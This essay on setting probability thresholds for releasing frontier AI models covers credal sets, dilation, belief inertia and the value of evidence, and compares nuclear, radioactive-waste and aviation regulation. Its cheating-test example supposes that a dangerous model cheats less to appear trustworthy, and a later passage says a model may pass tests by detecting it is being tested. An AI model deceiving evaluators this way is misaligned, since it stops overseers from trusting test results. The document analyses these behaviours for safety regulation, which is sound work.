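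Now suppose the developer proposes a safeguarded trial one-tenth the size, which would gain $0.6 billion if the model is safe and lose $10 billion if it is dangerous. Moderate confidence is enough for this trial, so the narrower interval applies. At a p of 0.05, the trial still has an expected value of $70 million, so it can go ahead.

Gamma-maximin with a single credal set cannot distinguish the trial from the full release, because dividing every payoff by ten divides every expected value by ten without changing its sign. The confidence approach lets a developer take small actions on moderately good evidence but requires better evidence for large ones. Many people would find that sensible, although it departs from expected value theory, in which the size of a bet doesn't affect whether someone who values every dollar equally should take it.

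The flexibility also creates a loophole. A developer could divide a full release into ten trials, each with less than $20 billion at stake. But all ten would use the same model, so if one is dangerous, they all are, and together they could cause the full $100 billion in losses. The rules would have to apply to the combined stakes of every release of the same model, and perhaps of closely related models.

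They would also have to define the stakes. *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) sets out a class of models that differ in how they do this. If each option has its own stakes, the trial needs only moderate confidence. If the stakes belong to the whole decision, then listing open release as an option, with its possible loss of $1,000 billion, could require the developer to use the wider interval for every option and so prevent the trial. The benefits forgone by holding back might also count as stakes.

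Hill's 2016 paper treats a preference as indeterminate when the decision-maker lacks enough confidence for the stakes. Safeguarded release is clearly preferable to holding back on the narrower interval, but either could be better on the wider one, so there is no preference. The developer must still act, and one of Hill's strategies for such cases is to rely only on beliefs held with enough confidence. In the release example, that would mean applying the worst-case rule to the wider interval. A regulator could also respond to the lack of a preference by requiring more tests before deciding.

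### Who would set the confidence levels

The approach needs two judgements, which different people should make. Evaluators who don't work for the developer and have access to its tests should judge how strongly the evidence supports each interval, which is a factual question. A legislature, or a regulator acting for it, should decide how much confidence society requires before it accepts a given loss, because that is a question of values.

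Hill (2018) defends the approach as a guide for policy under severe uncertainty in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*. The division of labour between evaluators and regulators is one of the best reasons to take it seriously. Two intervals with a confidence grade for each let a regulator see how the evaluators rate the evidence and apply its own standard to it, whereas with a single interval it can't separate the evidence from the developer's appetite for risk. The approach also suits climate policy, where the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already attaches grades of confidence to its findings. Global Network for Advanced Management (2017) mentions a paper on this by the philosopher Richard Bradley with Helgeson and Hill.

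The grades are a weak point because "moderate" and "high" have no fixed scale, and neither do "low" and "very low" in Anthropic's Risk Reports. Evaluators could define high confidence as a 95% chance that p lies in the interval, but that requires weights on the values of p, which the evidence may not supply. A better definition would specify which errors the interval must allow for. An interval might be graded moderate if it covers every estimate consistent with the tests as reported. To be graded high, it might also have to allow for the tests having missed an ability or for a safeguard not having run, as happened for almost a year with Anthropic's filters against biological weapons. Evaluators would then share a standard, though they could still disagree about whether an interval met it.

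The grade would also vary less for frontier AI than the trial suggests. A full release of a highly capable model nearly always has very high stakes, so the top grade would nearly always apply, and the method would amount to Gamma-maximin with a wide set. The choice of grade would matter mainly for trials, use inside the company and releases to a few vetted customers. The top grade must also exclude some values of p. If the required confidence kept rising with the stakes until no value was excluded, the method would become plain maximin and forbid any release that could end in catastrophe.

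## What new evidence and repeated decisions do to an imprecise threshold

Developers check their models against a threshold many times. Anthropic's policy, for example, requires a new Risk Report every three to six months. Each round of tests can change the range of probabilities behind a decision. With credal sets, a test can widen that range whatever the result, although one would expect more evidence to narrow it. Under some decision rules, a developer does better by not running the test.

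### How a test moves the range

The usual method is to update every distribution in the credal set separately by Bayes' rule and keep all the results. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, call this the generalized Bayes rule. After someone learns B, the new lower and upper probabilities of A are the smallest and largest values of

P(A and B) / P(B)

over all P in the set.

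Suppose the developer in the release example runs a test that a dangerous model fails 90% of the time and a safe model fails 10% of the time. The probability p that the model is dangerous then changes as follows:

| p before the test | p if the model passes | p if the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.009 |
| 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.32 |
| 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.50 |

If p is between 0.001 and 0.05, as the narrower evidence suggests, a pass brings the whole range below the limit of 0.01. The wider evidence allows p to be as high as 0.10, and a pass then leaves the upper end of the range just above the limit.

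The test moves the range but doesn't reduce the disagreement, because a pass divides everyone's odds of danger by nine and a failure multiplies them by nine. The odds at the top of the narrower range are about 53 times those at the bottom, both before the test and after either result.

If the test's accuracy is also uncertain, the disagreement grows. Suppose a dangerous model would fail the test anywhere from 50% to 95% of the time. After the model passes, the narrower range becomes 0.00006 to 0.028, whose ends differ by a factor of about 500, and the model no longer meets the limit.

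### Dilation

In these examples a pass at least lowers the upper end of the range. Sometimes every possible result raises that end. For example, someone tosses a fair coin and hides it, and X is an unrelated claim whose probability could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. A referee who knows how the coin landed and whether X is true announces whether "heads if and only if X" is true. That statement is true if the coin landed heads and X is true, or if it landed tails and X is false.

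Before the announcement, every distribution in the set gives heads a probability of 0.5. A distribution that gives X probability x gives "heads and X" a probability of 0.5x and "tails and not X" a probability of 0.5(1 − x). The referee announces "true" in either case, so the probability of that announcement is the sum, 0.5. If the referee announces "true", the probability of heads becomes 0.5x / 0.5, or x. If the referee announces "false", it becomes 1 − x. Since x ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 across the set, so does the probability of heads after either announcement.

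Statisticians call this dilation. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) describes it as a uniform loss of precision. If a rule required the upper probability of heads to be at most 0.6, the coin would meet the limit before the announcement and breach it afterwards, whatever the referee said.

A test of an AI model could have the same effect. Suppose evaluators agree that p is 0.008, just under the limit of 0.01. They give the model a chance to cheat on a task when nobody seems to be watching. A safe but careless model cheats half the time. A dangerous one might cheat more often, or it might cheat less often because it is trying to look trustworthy, so the evaluators can say only that it would cheat between 10% and 90% of the time. Whether or not the model cheats, p could then be anything from 0.0016 to 0.0143. The model met the limit before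 the test but fails it after either result, because the range now extends above 0.01.

The range widens because nobody knows which test result indicates danger. Evaluators could find out, perhaps by deliberately training some dangerous models and measuring how often they cheat. If those models cheated 70% to 90% of the time, p would be between 0.011 and 0.014 for a model that cheated and between 0.0016 and 0.0048 for one that didn't. The same test would then settle whether the model meets the limit.

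Gong and Meng trace dilation to missing information of this kind. In one of their examples, a fair draw assigns treatment I to one of two patients and treatment II to the other. Before the draw, the chance that the first patient improves more than the second is 1/2. After it, the chance could be anything from 0 to 1, because nobody has said which treatment is better.

### Whether dilation discredits credal sets

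The philosopher Roger White thinks dilation shows that something is wrong with imprecise probabilities. People should usually defer to their better-informed future selves. If someone knows that tomorrow's range for heads will be 0.1 to 0.9 whatever happens, it seems today's range should be the same. By the same reasoning, a model that is certain to breach a limit after the next test should count as breaching it now.

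The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the two announcements produce the same interval but different credal sets. A committee member who was 90% sure of X moves to 0.9 for heads after "true" and to 0.1 after "false". The average is still 0.5 for every member, so none has a reason to change today's opinion. The imprecision also existed before the announcement, since the probability of "heads and X" already ranged from 0.05 to 0.45. *Trust the Evidence* (Molinari 2023) therefore rejects the version of White's principle that compares only intervals, and proves that people with credal sets do defer to their informed selves under two other principles.

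This is a good defence of credal sets but a poor one of thresholds based only on the interval for one event. Such a threshold treats both results of the cheating test the same way. A rule that compares options may be less sensitive. In that example, safeguarded release has the highest lower expectation both before the test ($5.2 billion) and after it ($4.5 billion).

Another response is to change the updating rule. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023), partly motivated by dilation, studies rules that can make a set narrower. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) adds further levels of confidence above the ordinary probabilities, and the highest level in effect prevents the dilation. But Gong and Meng show that the same evidence can widen a range under one of two established alternatives, Dempster's rule and the Geometric rule, and narrow it under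 the other. In *Comparative Opinion Loss*, Eva and Stern find losses of opinion similar to dilation in a much broader class of theories than those that use credal sets.

### Inertia

New evidence can also fail to narrow a credal set. Suppose the developer has no idea how likely the model is to be dangerous, so the set contains every value of p from 0 to 1. Bayes' rule never changes a probability of 0 or 1, and the values in between, once updated, still cover the whole range between them. The range therefore stays 0 to 1 after any number of tests. Excluding only 0 and 1 doesn't help, because the set still contains values arbitrarily close to 1.

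Walley, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, wasn't troubled by this. He regarded such a set as a trivial model of complete ignorance and pointed out that sets which exclude only a little can lead to reasonable conclusions. That is true, but the little they exclude matters. If a dangerous model fails each test 90% of the time and a safe one fails 10% of the time, and the results are otherwise unrelated, the number of passes needed to bring the upper end below 0.01 is:

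| Upper end of the range before testing | Passes needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 2 |
| 0.999 | 6 |
| 0.99999 | 8 |
| 1 | no number is enough |

The evidence doesn't determine whether to start at 0.999 or 0.99999. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes this as a dilemma for anyone who wants beliefs to reflect only the evidence, because the ways of escaping inertia seem to go beyond the evidence. Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that inertia is a general problem.

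One possible remedy is to discard distributions that predicted the results very badly. Suppose the evaluators start with every value from 0 to 1 and drop any distribution that gave the results less than a tenth of the probability that the best one did. After three passes, this removes the values of p that began above about 0.90 and lowers the upper end to 0.012. After four passes, the upper end is 0.0014. The cut-off of a tenth is arbitrary, but a regulator can choose it before anyone sees the results, which is harder to abuse than choosing a starting range for each model.

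All these counts assume that the tests provide independent evidence. A model that passes one test because it detects that it is being tested will probably pass the others for the same reason, so eight passes may provide little more evidence than one.

Bayesians often answer complaints about starting opinions by saying that these "wash out" as shared evidence accumulates. But Stewart and Nielsen, in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, cite the observation that the short run is often of greater interest. This is surely true for frontier AI, where a new model may arrive before the evidence about the old one has settled much. The long run doesn't help either in some models of imprecision, where *Divisive conditioning* (1997) finds that dilation persists.

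### Paying to avoid a test

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone with a single probability never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before making a choice. The evidence lets them choose the best option for each result instead of one option for all results, so their expected value is at least as high as it would be without looking.

The theorem fails for Gamma-maximin, which judges each option by its worst expected value. A bet on the hidden coin that wins 1 for heads and loses 0.6 for tails is worth 1.6h − 0.6, where h is the probability of heads. Before the announcement, h is 0.5 and the bet is worth 0.2, so the bettor accepts. After the announcement, h could be as low as 0.1, which would make the bet worth −0.44, so the bettor refuses and gets nothing. A bettor who foresees this would pay any amount below 0.2 to avoid hearing the referee.

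Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, explain a similar case by imagining the credal set as a committee. Each member would welcome the news if they alone controlled the bet. A member who is 90% sure of X would bet after hearing "true", refuse after hearing "false", and expect to gain 0.42. But after either announcement, the committee's most pessimistic member decides whether to bet, so the members can all agree that the committee shouldn't listen.

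The danger lies in tests whose results nobody knows how to interpret, and most tests aren't like this. With the release test described earlier, on the narrower evidence, a developer following Gamma-maximin would release the model with safeguards if it passed and hold it back if it failed. The worst expected value of this policy is $4.6 billion, compared with $0.7 billion for safeguarded release without a test, so the developer should be willing to pay a great deal for the test.

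More permissive rules do better. Maximality rejects an option only if some rival is better under every distribution. Bradley and Steele prove that it never requires anyone to avoid free evidence, although it sometimes permits doing so. After the news, the committee might make the same choices that any given member would make alone. By Good's theorem, that member expects those choices to be at least as good as not learning. In the coin example, the member who is 90% sure of X thinks listening could be worth −0.22, 0, 0.2 or 0.42, depending on what the committee does. Not listening is worth 0.2, which isn't clearly better. The result also covers E-admissibility, which keeps every option that some reasonable probability favours.

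Bradley and Steele think a rule for imprecise probabilities can't improve on this. It seems acceptable as a theory of what an individual may rationally do. A regulator needs more, because a developer that is permitted to skip a test may well skip it.

Good's theorem also assumes that learning has no side effects. Bradley and Steele mention someone who is deciding whether to read a detective novel and would rather not hear who did it. A developer may avoid a test out of self-interest, because a record of an alarming result could make it liable in court or delay a profitable release. The test can therefore cost the company money even if it costs society nothing.

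### Committing to a plan

The bettor's trouble comes from deciding again after the announcement. Someone who could commit in advance would compare whole plans:

| Plan | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Bet whatever the referee says | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bet only after "true" | −0.22 | 0.42 |
| Bet only after "false" | −0.22 | 0.42 |
| Never bet | 0 | 0 |

Gamma-maximin selects the first plan. The bettor then has no reason to pay to avoid the news, but makes no use of it either.

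Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, explain the difference between the plan and the later choice with two games against a bookie. In the first, the bookie picks a distribution from the set before the news arrives, and the best strategy is to follow the plan. In the second, the bookie picks after seeing the news, and the best strategy is to decide afresh. Each strategy is consistent within its own game.

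For a risk threshold, the source of the danger determines whether a developer should follow a plan made before a test or reconsider the decision once the results are out. Whether a model has a hidden tendency to deceive is already settled when the test begins, and the result doesn't change it, so a plan made beforehand suits that case. The developer should reconsider when the danger comes from attackers who can read the published results before choosing their method.

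The plan and the later choice always agree if the credal set is "rectangular" and every distribution in it gives every result some chance. A rectangular set contains every distribution formed by combining any member's probabilities for the news with any member's probabilities after each possible piece of news. But enlarging a set to make it rectangular can discard information. For the coin, the enlarged set would include a distribution that gives heads a probability of 0.9 after "true" and 0.9 after "false", and therefore 0.9 before the announcement. The coin would then breach the limit of 0.6 before the announcement as well as after it. The rule would be consistent, but only because the enlarged set no longer reflected the knowledge that the coin was fair.

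### Elga's two bets

Repeated decisions cause difficulties even when no new evidence arrives between them. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines a person who knows they will be offered two bets on a claim H, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5.

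Anyone with a single probability for H takes at least one of bets A and B, because A has a positive expected value when H is less than 60% likely and B has one when H is more than 40% likely. But if the probability of H could be anything from 10% to 80%, each bet has a positive expected value at some probabilities in that range and a negative one at others. E-admissibility then permits the person to refuse A and then refuse B. Elga considers it irrational to refuse both, and concludes that perfectly rational people have precise probabilities.

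A regulator could make this mistake when buying defences. Suppose an attack will come by one of two routes, and a defence against either costs $10 million and saves $25 million if the attack comes that way. Buying both is certain to save a net $5 million. But a regulator that buys a defence only if it is worth its cost on its own, under every reasonable probability, would buy neither.

Elga considers several ways to rule out the double refusal and rejects them all. One could bet using the midpoint of the range, but if the evidence doesn't support a probability of exactly 0.45, it is odd to insist that a ticket paying $100 is worth exactly $45. One could narrow the range after each choice to fit that choice, but then putting on a raincoat would be a reason to expect rain.

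A more promising proposal distinguishes narrow requirements, which apply to each choice separately, from wide ones, which apply to the whole sequence. A wide requirement could forbid refusing both bets without saying which one to take. Elga objects that someone who cares only about money faces the same payoffs from bet B whether or not she has already refused bet A, so her earlier refusal shouldn't matter. This objection has some force against an individual, but much less against a public body, which has good reasons to keep track of its earlier decisions and judge them together.

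Elga also had to withdraw his claim that Gamma-maximin permits refusing both bets. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he accepts a correction from Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. A person who looks ahead sees that refusing A would lead to refusing B, for a total of zero, while accepting A would lead to accepting B as a hedge, for a sure $5. Gamma-maximin therefore requires accepting both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Chandler, who replies to Elga in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, with a similar point about decision rules. But this defence of Gamma-maximin depends on knowing that B is coming, and a regulator seldom knows which model it will have to judge next. It also relies on the same foresight that leads a Gamma-maximin chooser to pay to avoid evidence, as Elga notes.

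Bradley and Steele also defend the permissive rules, arguing that a rule can legitimately allow someone to refuse both bets. They add that if Elga's argument worked, it would also show that any two goods are comparable, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from a pair of bets.

### What to settle before testing again

A framework that requires models to be re-tested should set the starting range of probabilities and the updating rule before the results arrive. The range has to exclude some values near 1, or no number of passed tests will clear a model, and the framework should give the reason for excluding them. If it discards distributions that predicted badly, it needs to state the cut-off.

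For each test, evaluators should write down how often they expect dangerous and safe models to produce each result, with ranges where they are unsure. Anyone can then calculate in advance how each result would change p. If the upper end would exceed the limit whatever the result, as in the cheating example, the evaluators must first find out what the results mean. They shouldn't treat the wider range as a new sign of danger, or skip the test to keep the old permission. The framework should make the important tests compulsory, since neither Gamma-maximin nor the permissive rules can be relied on to make a developer run them.

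The developer should also say beforehand what it will do after each result and which later events would reopen the decision, such as attackers adapting or the discovery that a safeguard had not run. This works only if the developer can reverse the release. The developer can withdraw a model from its own servers after a bad result, but not from people who have downloaded it, so an open release should wait for any test that could change the decision.

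## How nuclear, waste and aviation regulators compare an uncertain estimate with a fixed number

Regulators of nuclear power, radioactive waste and aircraft have limited the probability of rare disasters for decades, using estimates that can be wrong by large factors. They write each limit as a single number and handle the uncertainty through rules that specify which figure from an estimate to compare with the limit and what else an applicant has to show. Some environmental and food regulators publish ranges instead.

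### Limits on core damage in American reactors

In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted the goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the other risks people face. If someone living near a plant has a one-in-2,000 chance each year of dying in another kind of accident, the plant may add no more than one chance in two million.

Checking a plant against this goal directly would require modeling the weather, the evacuation and the radiation doses as well as the reactor. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), a guide for plant owners, uses two substitutes that depend mainly on the plant. The benchmarks are one in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year) for damage to the reactor core, and one in 100,000 per reactor-year for a large release of radioactive material before people nearby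 can be protected. Koessler and colleagues propose a similar step for AI, from a limit on harm to a limit on something easier to estimate.

The guide applies when an owner wants to change an approved plant, for example by testing a valve less often. The NRC's response depends on how much the change would add to the frequency of core damage:

| Increase per reactor-year | NRC's response |
|---|---|
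| Less than 1 in a million | considers the change, usually without a calculation of the plant's total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | considers the change only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | does not normally consider the change |

The NRC first compares the mean of the owner's estimate with these figures. It regards the mean as adequate for uncertainty about inputs, such as a pump's failure rate, but not for expert disagreement about how to model something, such as human error, or for causes of accidents that the analysis may have left out.

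To deal with disagreements about modelling, the owner must look for reasonable alternative assumptions that would push the result towards failure, and show that the change would generally still pass under them. An alternative is reasonable if the technical community broadly accepts it and its basis is at least as sound as that of the assumption it would replace. A worst-case rule such as Gamma-maximin needs this kind of standard for admitting estimates. The standard stops one eccentric estimate from deciding the outcome, but it could also exclude a correct warning that few experts yet accept.

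If the analysis leaves out some causes, the owner can extend it, accept a stricter limit or argue that those causes would not affect the decision. The owner can also redesign the change so that it doesn't affect the parts of the plant that the analysis omits. The NRC's companion guidance, NUREG-1855, covers all three sources of uncertainty in more detail.

The NRC describes the lines between its categories as "intentionally blurry", which leaves its staff room for judgement. Owners who can approve their own changes under some programmes don't have that room. If the estimate exceeds the guideline, they must treat it as a failure or apply to the NRC. Frontier AI developers mostly approve their own releases, so this stricter rule is the better model for them.

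### Means and percentiles

The choice between a mean and a percentile can decide whether a plant passes. Suppose the estimated annual rate of core damage has a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The median is 0.00001, and the 95th percentile, the value that the rate has a 95% chance of falling below, is 0.0001. The standard deviation of the natural logarithm is then

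σ = ln(0.0001 / 0.00001) / 1.645 = 1.40

and the mean is

median × e^(σ²/2) = 0.00001 × 2.66, or about 0.000027.

With a limit of 0.00005, the plant passes by its median and its mean but fails by its 95th percentile, which is twice the limit. The mean is higher than the median because the high values are so much larger than the low ones. Keeping the median at 0.00001 and changing only the spread gives these results:

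| 95th percentile | Mean | Chance that the rate exceeds 0.00005 | Figures that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 0.000012 | 1% | median, mean, 95th percentile |
| 0.0001 | 0.000027 | 13% | median, mean |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 28% | median |

A rule based on the mean therefore penalises uncertainty. In the last row, the mean is ten times the limit although the median is unchanged. The three plants would all get the same result under a rule based on the median.

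A test based on the mean can be stricter than one based on the 95th percentile. Suppose there is a 96% chance that the rate is 0.00001 and a 4% chance that it is 0.01. The 95th percentile is 0.00001, which passes easily, but the mean is about 0.0004, eight times the limit. Banks face the same problem with value at risk, a percentile of possible losses. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that value at risk gives no information about losses beyond that percentile. Banks therefore also calculate the average loss in those worst cases. A regulator worried about catastrophe has good reason to calculate a similar average.

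The mean is also easy to miscalculate. Suppose two identical pumps must both fail to cause an accident, and the failure probability they share is uncertain, with a median of 0.001 and a 95th percentile of 0.01. The mean probability that both fail is the mean of the square, about 0.00005. Squaring the mean instead gives about 0.000007, a seventh as much, because it ignores the fact that if one pump is worse than expected, so is the other. The NRC tells owners to account for this link unless they can show that it doesn't matter.

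A mean is hard to use for AI mainly because it requires weights on the possible values. Reactor analysts can base many of their weights on records of pumps, valves and generators. In the release example, two equally natural ways of spreading the weight evenly gave means that differed by a factor of about two. If a rule specified the mean but not the source of the weights, the developer would choose that source.

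### Buried waste and the mean of 300 curves

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets two limits on releases from buried radioactive waste over 10,000 years in its *Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Management and Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel*. The chance of releasing more than a stated amount must be below one in 10, and the chance of releasing more than ten times that amount must be below one in 1,000. For plutonium, the stated amount is 100 curies for every million curies of long-lived waste from weapons production. *Containment requirements*, CustomsMobile's online copy of the rule, still showed both limits in February 2026.

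The Department of Energy's *Results of Performance Assessments* (2014) describes how the department tests the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in a salt formation in New Mexico, against these limits. For the 2009 assessment, the department's analysts sampled 300 sets of values for 56 uncertain quantities. For each set, they simulated 10,000 possible futures and plotted a curve showing the probability of exceeding each size of release.

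The number 300 comes from a requirement that the highest curve have at least a 95% chance of lying above the 99th percentile of all possible curves. The chance that 300 random curves all lie below that percentile is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The department has to publish the full range of curves, but it passes or fails on their mean, and it must show with at least 95% statistical confidence that the mean complies.

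One of the 300 curves in the 2009 assessment exceeded the limit that applies at a probability of one in 10. Under a worst-case rule, the repository would have failed. The EPA decided that the curve did not affect compliance, because only the mean counts. The department traced the curve to releases of contaminated brine, which its model had overestimated. Publishing every curve was still useful because it exposed this fault in the model.

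The same assessment shows that a mean can be more cautious than a high percentile. At a probability of one in 1,000, the mean release was 1.10 times the stated amount, while the 90th percentile was 1.00 times. A few very high curves pulled the mean above at least 90% of the curves. Both figures were far below the limit of 10 times the stated amount.

The requirement for 95% confidence covers only sampling error. The analysts divide the curves into three sets of 100, average each set, and calculate the confidence interval from the differences between the averages. In 2009, the interval ran from 0.37 to 1.77 around the mean of 1.10. It shows how much the mean might change if they drew new samples from the same distributions. Running more simulations would narrow the interval but wouldn't show whether the distributions or the model are right. An AI developer could meet a similar requirement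 by running its risk model more times, even if experts still disagreed a hundredfold about the number of attackers.

The EPA fixes assumptions in advance for some questions that nobody can answer. Its non-binding guidance lets analysts ignore events with less than a one-in-10,000 chance of happening in 10,000 years. If the site is near sedimentary rock, they also need not assume that future prospectors will drill more than 30 boreholes per square kilometre in that time. The rule itself lets analysts count on guards and fences for only the first 100 years.

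An AI regulator could similarly fix the number of attempted attacks that every developer has to assume. That would make the estimates comparable and prevent developers from choosing a convenient number. But the result would be a standard calculation rather than anyone's best estimate of the risk.

The EPA requires a "reasonable expectation" of compliance and accepts that proof in the ordinary sense is impossible over such a long period. Under the guidance, relying on the numerical predictions alone may not be appropriate.

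### British and Dutch limits

British nuclear regulators use two limits for the annual risk of death to a member of the public. Koessler and colleagues report that the risk is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between the two, the operator has to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

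A band whose upper limit is a hundred times its lower limit can contain a very imprecise estimate. In the release example, p is the probability that the model is dangerous, and the evidence leaves open every value from 0.001 to either 0.05 or 0.10. Both ranges would lie within a band from 0.001 to 0.1. The developer would then neither pass nor fail outright, and the question would be which safeguards it has to add.

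Compared with open release, safeguarded release gives up $4 billion of benefit if the model is safe and avoids $900 billion of loss if it is dangerous. When p is 0.05, the expected saving is $45 billion, far more than the expected cost. When p is 0.001, the expected saving is only $0.9 billion, and the expected cost is about 4.4 times that. If the regulator regarded a cost as grossly disproportionate only when it was at least ten times the expected saving, the developer would have to add the safeguards at every p in either range.

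The rule settles the choice between open and safeguarded release here without a precise value of p, because it deliberately favours safety. If the safeguards cost $20 billion, the imprecision would matter, because the ratio would be about 22 at the low end of the range and less than 1 at p = 0.05.

Dutch nuclear rules limit the annual probability of an accident, and the limit falls with the square of the number of deaths. An accident that kills at least ten people must have an annual probability below one in 100,000. For 100 deaths, the limit is one in ten million, and for 1,000 deaths, it is one in a billion. One accident that kills 1,000 people therefore counts as much worse than 100 accidents that kill ten each.

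This severity is a drawback when the size of the harm is uncertain. If analysts can't tell whether an accident would kill 100 people or 1,000, the probability the rule permits is uncertain by a factor of 100. Estimates of the harm from AI can easily differ by a factor of 10, as in this example.

### One in a billion per flight-hour

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits each kind of catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour, a number that came from accident statistics. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. This suggested a limit of one in ten million for all such failures together. Engineers assumed that an aircraft might have 100 potentially catastrophic kinds of failure, so they allowed each one a hundredth of that total. If an aircraft had 1,000, each could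 meet its limit while the total risk was ten times what the regulators intended.

Engineers can't observe a rate that low in a test, but they can calculate it for hardware. If two hydraulic systems fail independently, each once in 100,000 flight-hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Besides using this arithmetic, the FAA requires, in rules it revised in 2024, that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

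The calculation doesn't work for software, which fails because of design mistakes rather than wear. Every copy shares those mistakes, so two computers running the same program can fail together when they receive the same unusual input. Engineers can't get the number from testing either, because to be 95% confident that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, they would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine.

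Aviation regulators judge software by how its developers made it. Under the industry standard, DO-178C, developers classify each program by the worst failure it could contribute to. For the most serious class, they have to trace every requirement through the code to a test, and people who didn't write the code have to check much of the work. This process doesn't produce a probability of failure.

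It also depends on the requirements being right. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, after a single faulty sensor on each caused a flight-control program to push the nose down repeatedly. The program did what its specification required, but Boeing had underestimated how dangerous that behaviour was.

### What the accident record shows about predicted rates

Critics of numerical risk limits argue that predicted accident rates are too low because the calculations omit causes that nobody thought of. Three accidents at commercial power reactors have severely damaged the core: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The world's power reactors have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. If every reactor had the same rate of core damage and accidents were independent, that record would be more or less surprising depending on the rate:

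| Core-damage rate per reactor-year | Expected accidents in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 32% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.1% |

The first rate is the NRC's benchmark. The second is roughly what the US Reactor Safety Study, the first large probabilistic study of reactor accidents, estimated in 1975. The record is compatible with the benchmark but very hard to reconcile with an average rate of one in 100,000, a figure some studies of individual plants have predicted.

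Three accidents are too few for either side to rely on heavily. Allowing only for chance, they are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in 32,000 to one in 2,300. The count itself could also change. One could exclude Chernobyl because American regulators never approved its design, or count five damaged cores instead of three accidents, because three reactors melted down at Fukushima and the benchmark applies to each reactor separately.

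The causes of the accidents are stronger evidence for the critics. Fukushima's original designers allowed for a tsunami of about three metres. The plant's operator later raised that figure to about six, but the tsunami that struck was more than twice that height. It flooded the backup power supplies of several reactors at once, so equipment that looked independent in normal conditions failed together. The NRC accepts that analysts can't yet calculate explicitly how a plant's management and organisation affect its risk.

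Omitted causes distort the lowest estimates most. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an analysis has missed something that causes core damage once in 1,000 reactor-years. This adds about 0.00001 per reactor-year to the expected rate. An estimate of 0.0001 would rise by about a tenth, but an estimate of 0.000001 would become about 11 times as large. A very low estimate is therefore credible only if the analysts have good reason to believe they have left almost nothing out.

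Probabilistic analysis did have one advantage over the older methods, in that it was well suited to modelling chains of equipment failures and human errors. Touzet and colleagues note that Three Mile Island involved such a chain, and that these chains had been hard to predict with the traditional approach of checking a fixed list of accidents.

### Defence in depth

Regulators say they don't rely on the numbers alone for safety. They also use defence in depth, which means several layers of protection, so that people remain safe if one fails. The NRC lists four layers for a reactor: a robust design that avoids trouble, systems that prevent core damage if trouble occurs, a containment building, and measures such as evacuation that protect people from a release. It considers these an effective way to allow for unforeseen failures that no calculation includes. A proposed change to a plant must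 preserve a reasonable balance among the layers, even if the calculated increase in risk is tiny. For buried waste, the EPA requires both natural and engineered barriers.

This is a good reply as long as the layers don't share a weakness. If four layers each fail one time in 10 and are independent, all four fail together one time in 10,000. If something also has a one-in-100 chance of disabling them all, the chance of total failure rises to about one in 100, and adding a fifth layer would hardly change it. The NRC therefore looks for diversity and independence as well as the number of layers. It also prefers protection built into the plant to protection that relies heavily on procedures and human action.

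AI safeguards often don't meet that standard. A developer may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its answers with a second model and monitor its use with a third. If all three models were trained on similar data, the same trick may work on all of them. A safeguard can also be missing without anyone noticing, as when Anthropic's bioweapon filters failed to run on some conversations for almost a year.

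### Five industries and the analogy with AI

Touzet and colleagues compared how five industries use risk models, and found that each combines calculated probabilities with tests that ignore probability:

| Industry | Tests that largely ignore probability | Use of probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | the plant must withstand a list of severe accidents under pessimistic assumptions | estimates of core damage, releases and harm to the public |
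| Aviation | the aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst point in take-off | grades for the likelihood and severity of hazards |
| Cybersecurity | severity scores for known weaknesses | simulated financial losses |
| Finance | banks must withstand a specified recession or market crash | limits on the probability of large losses |
| Submarines | inspectors need verifiable evidence that the hull and other critical parts meet requirements | studies of new hazards, such as lithium-ion batteries |

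The US Navy's submarine programme goes furthest, refusing to accept probabilistic estimates as grounds for certification because nobody can verify them. It bases certification on measurements and tests, and uses probabilistic estimates mainly where experience is lacking. A regulator that copied the programme would put little weight on any developer's estimate of p and would ask which facts about the model the developer could demonstrate.

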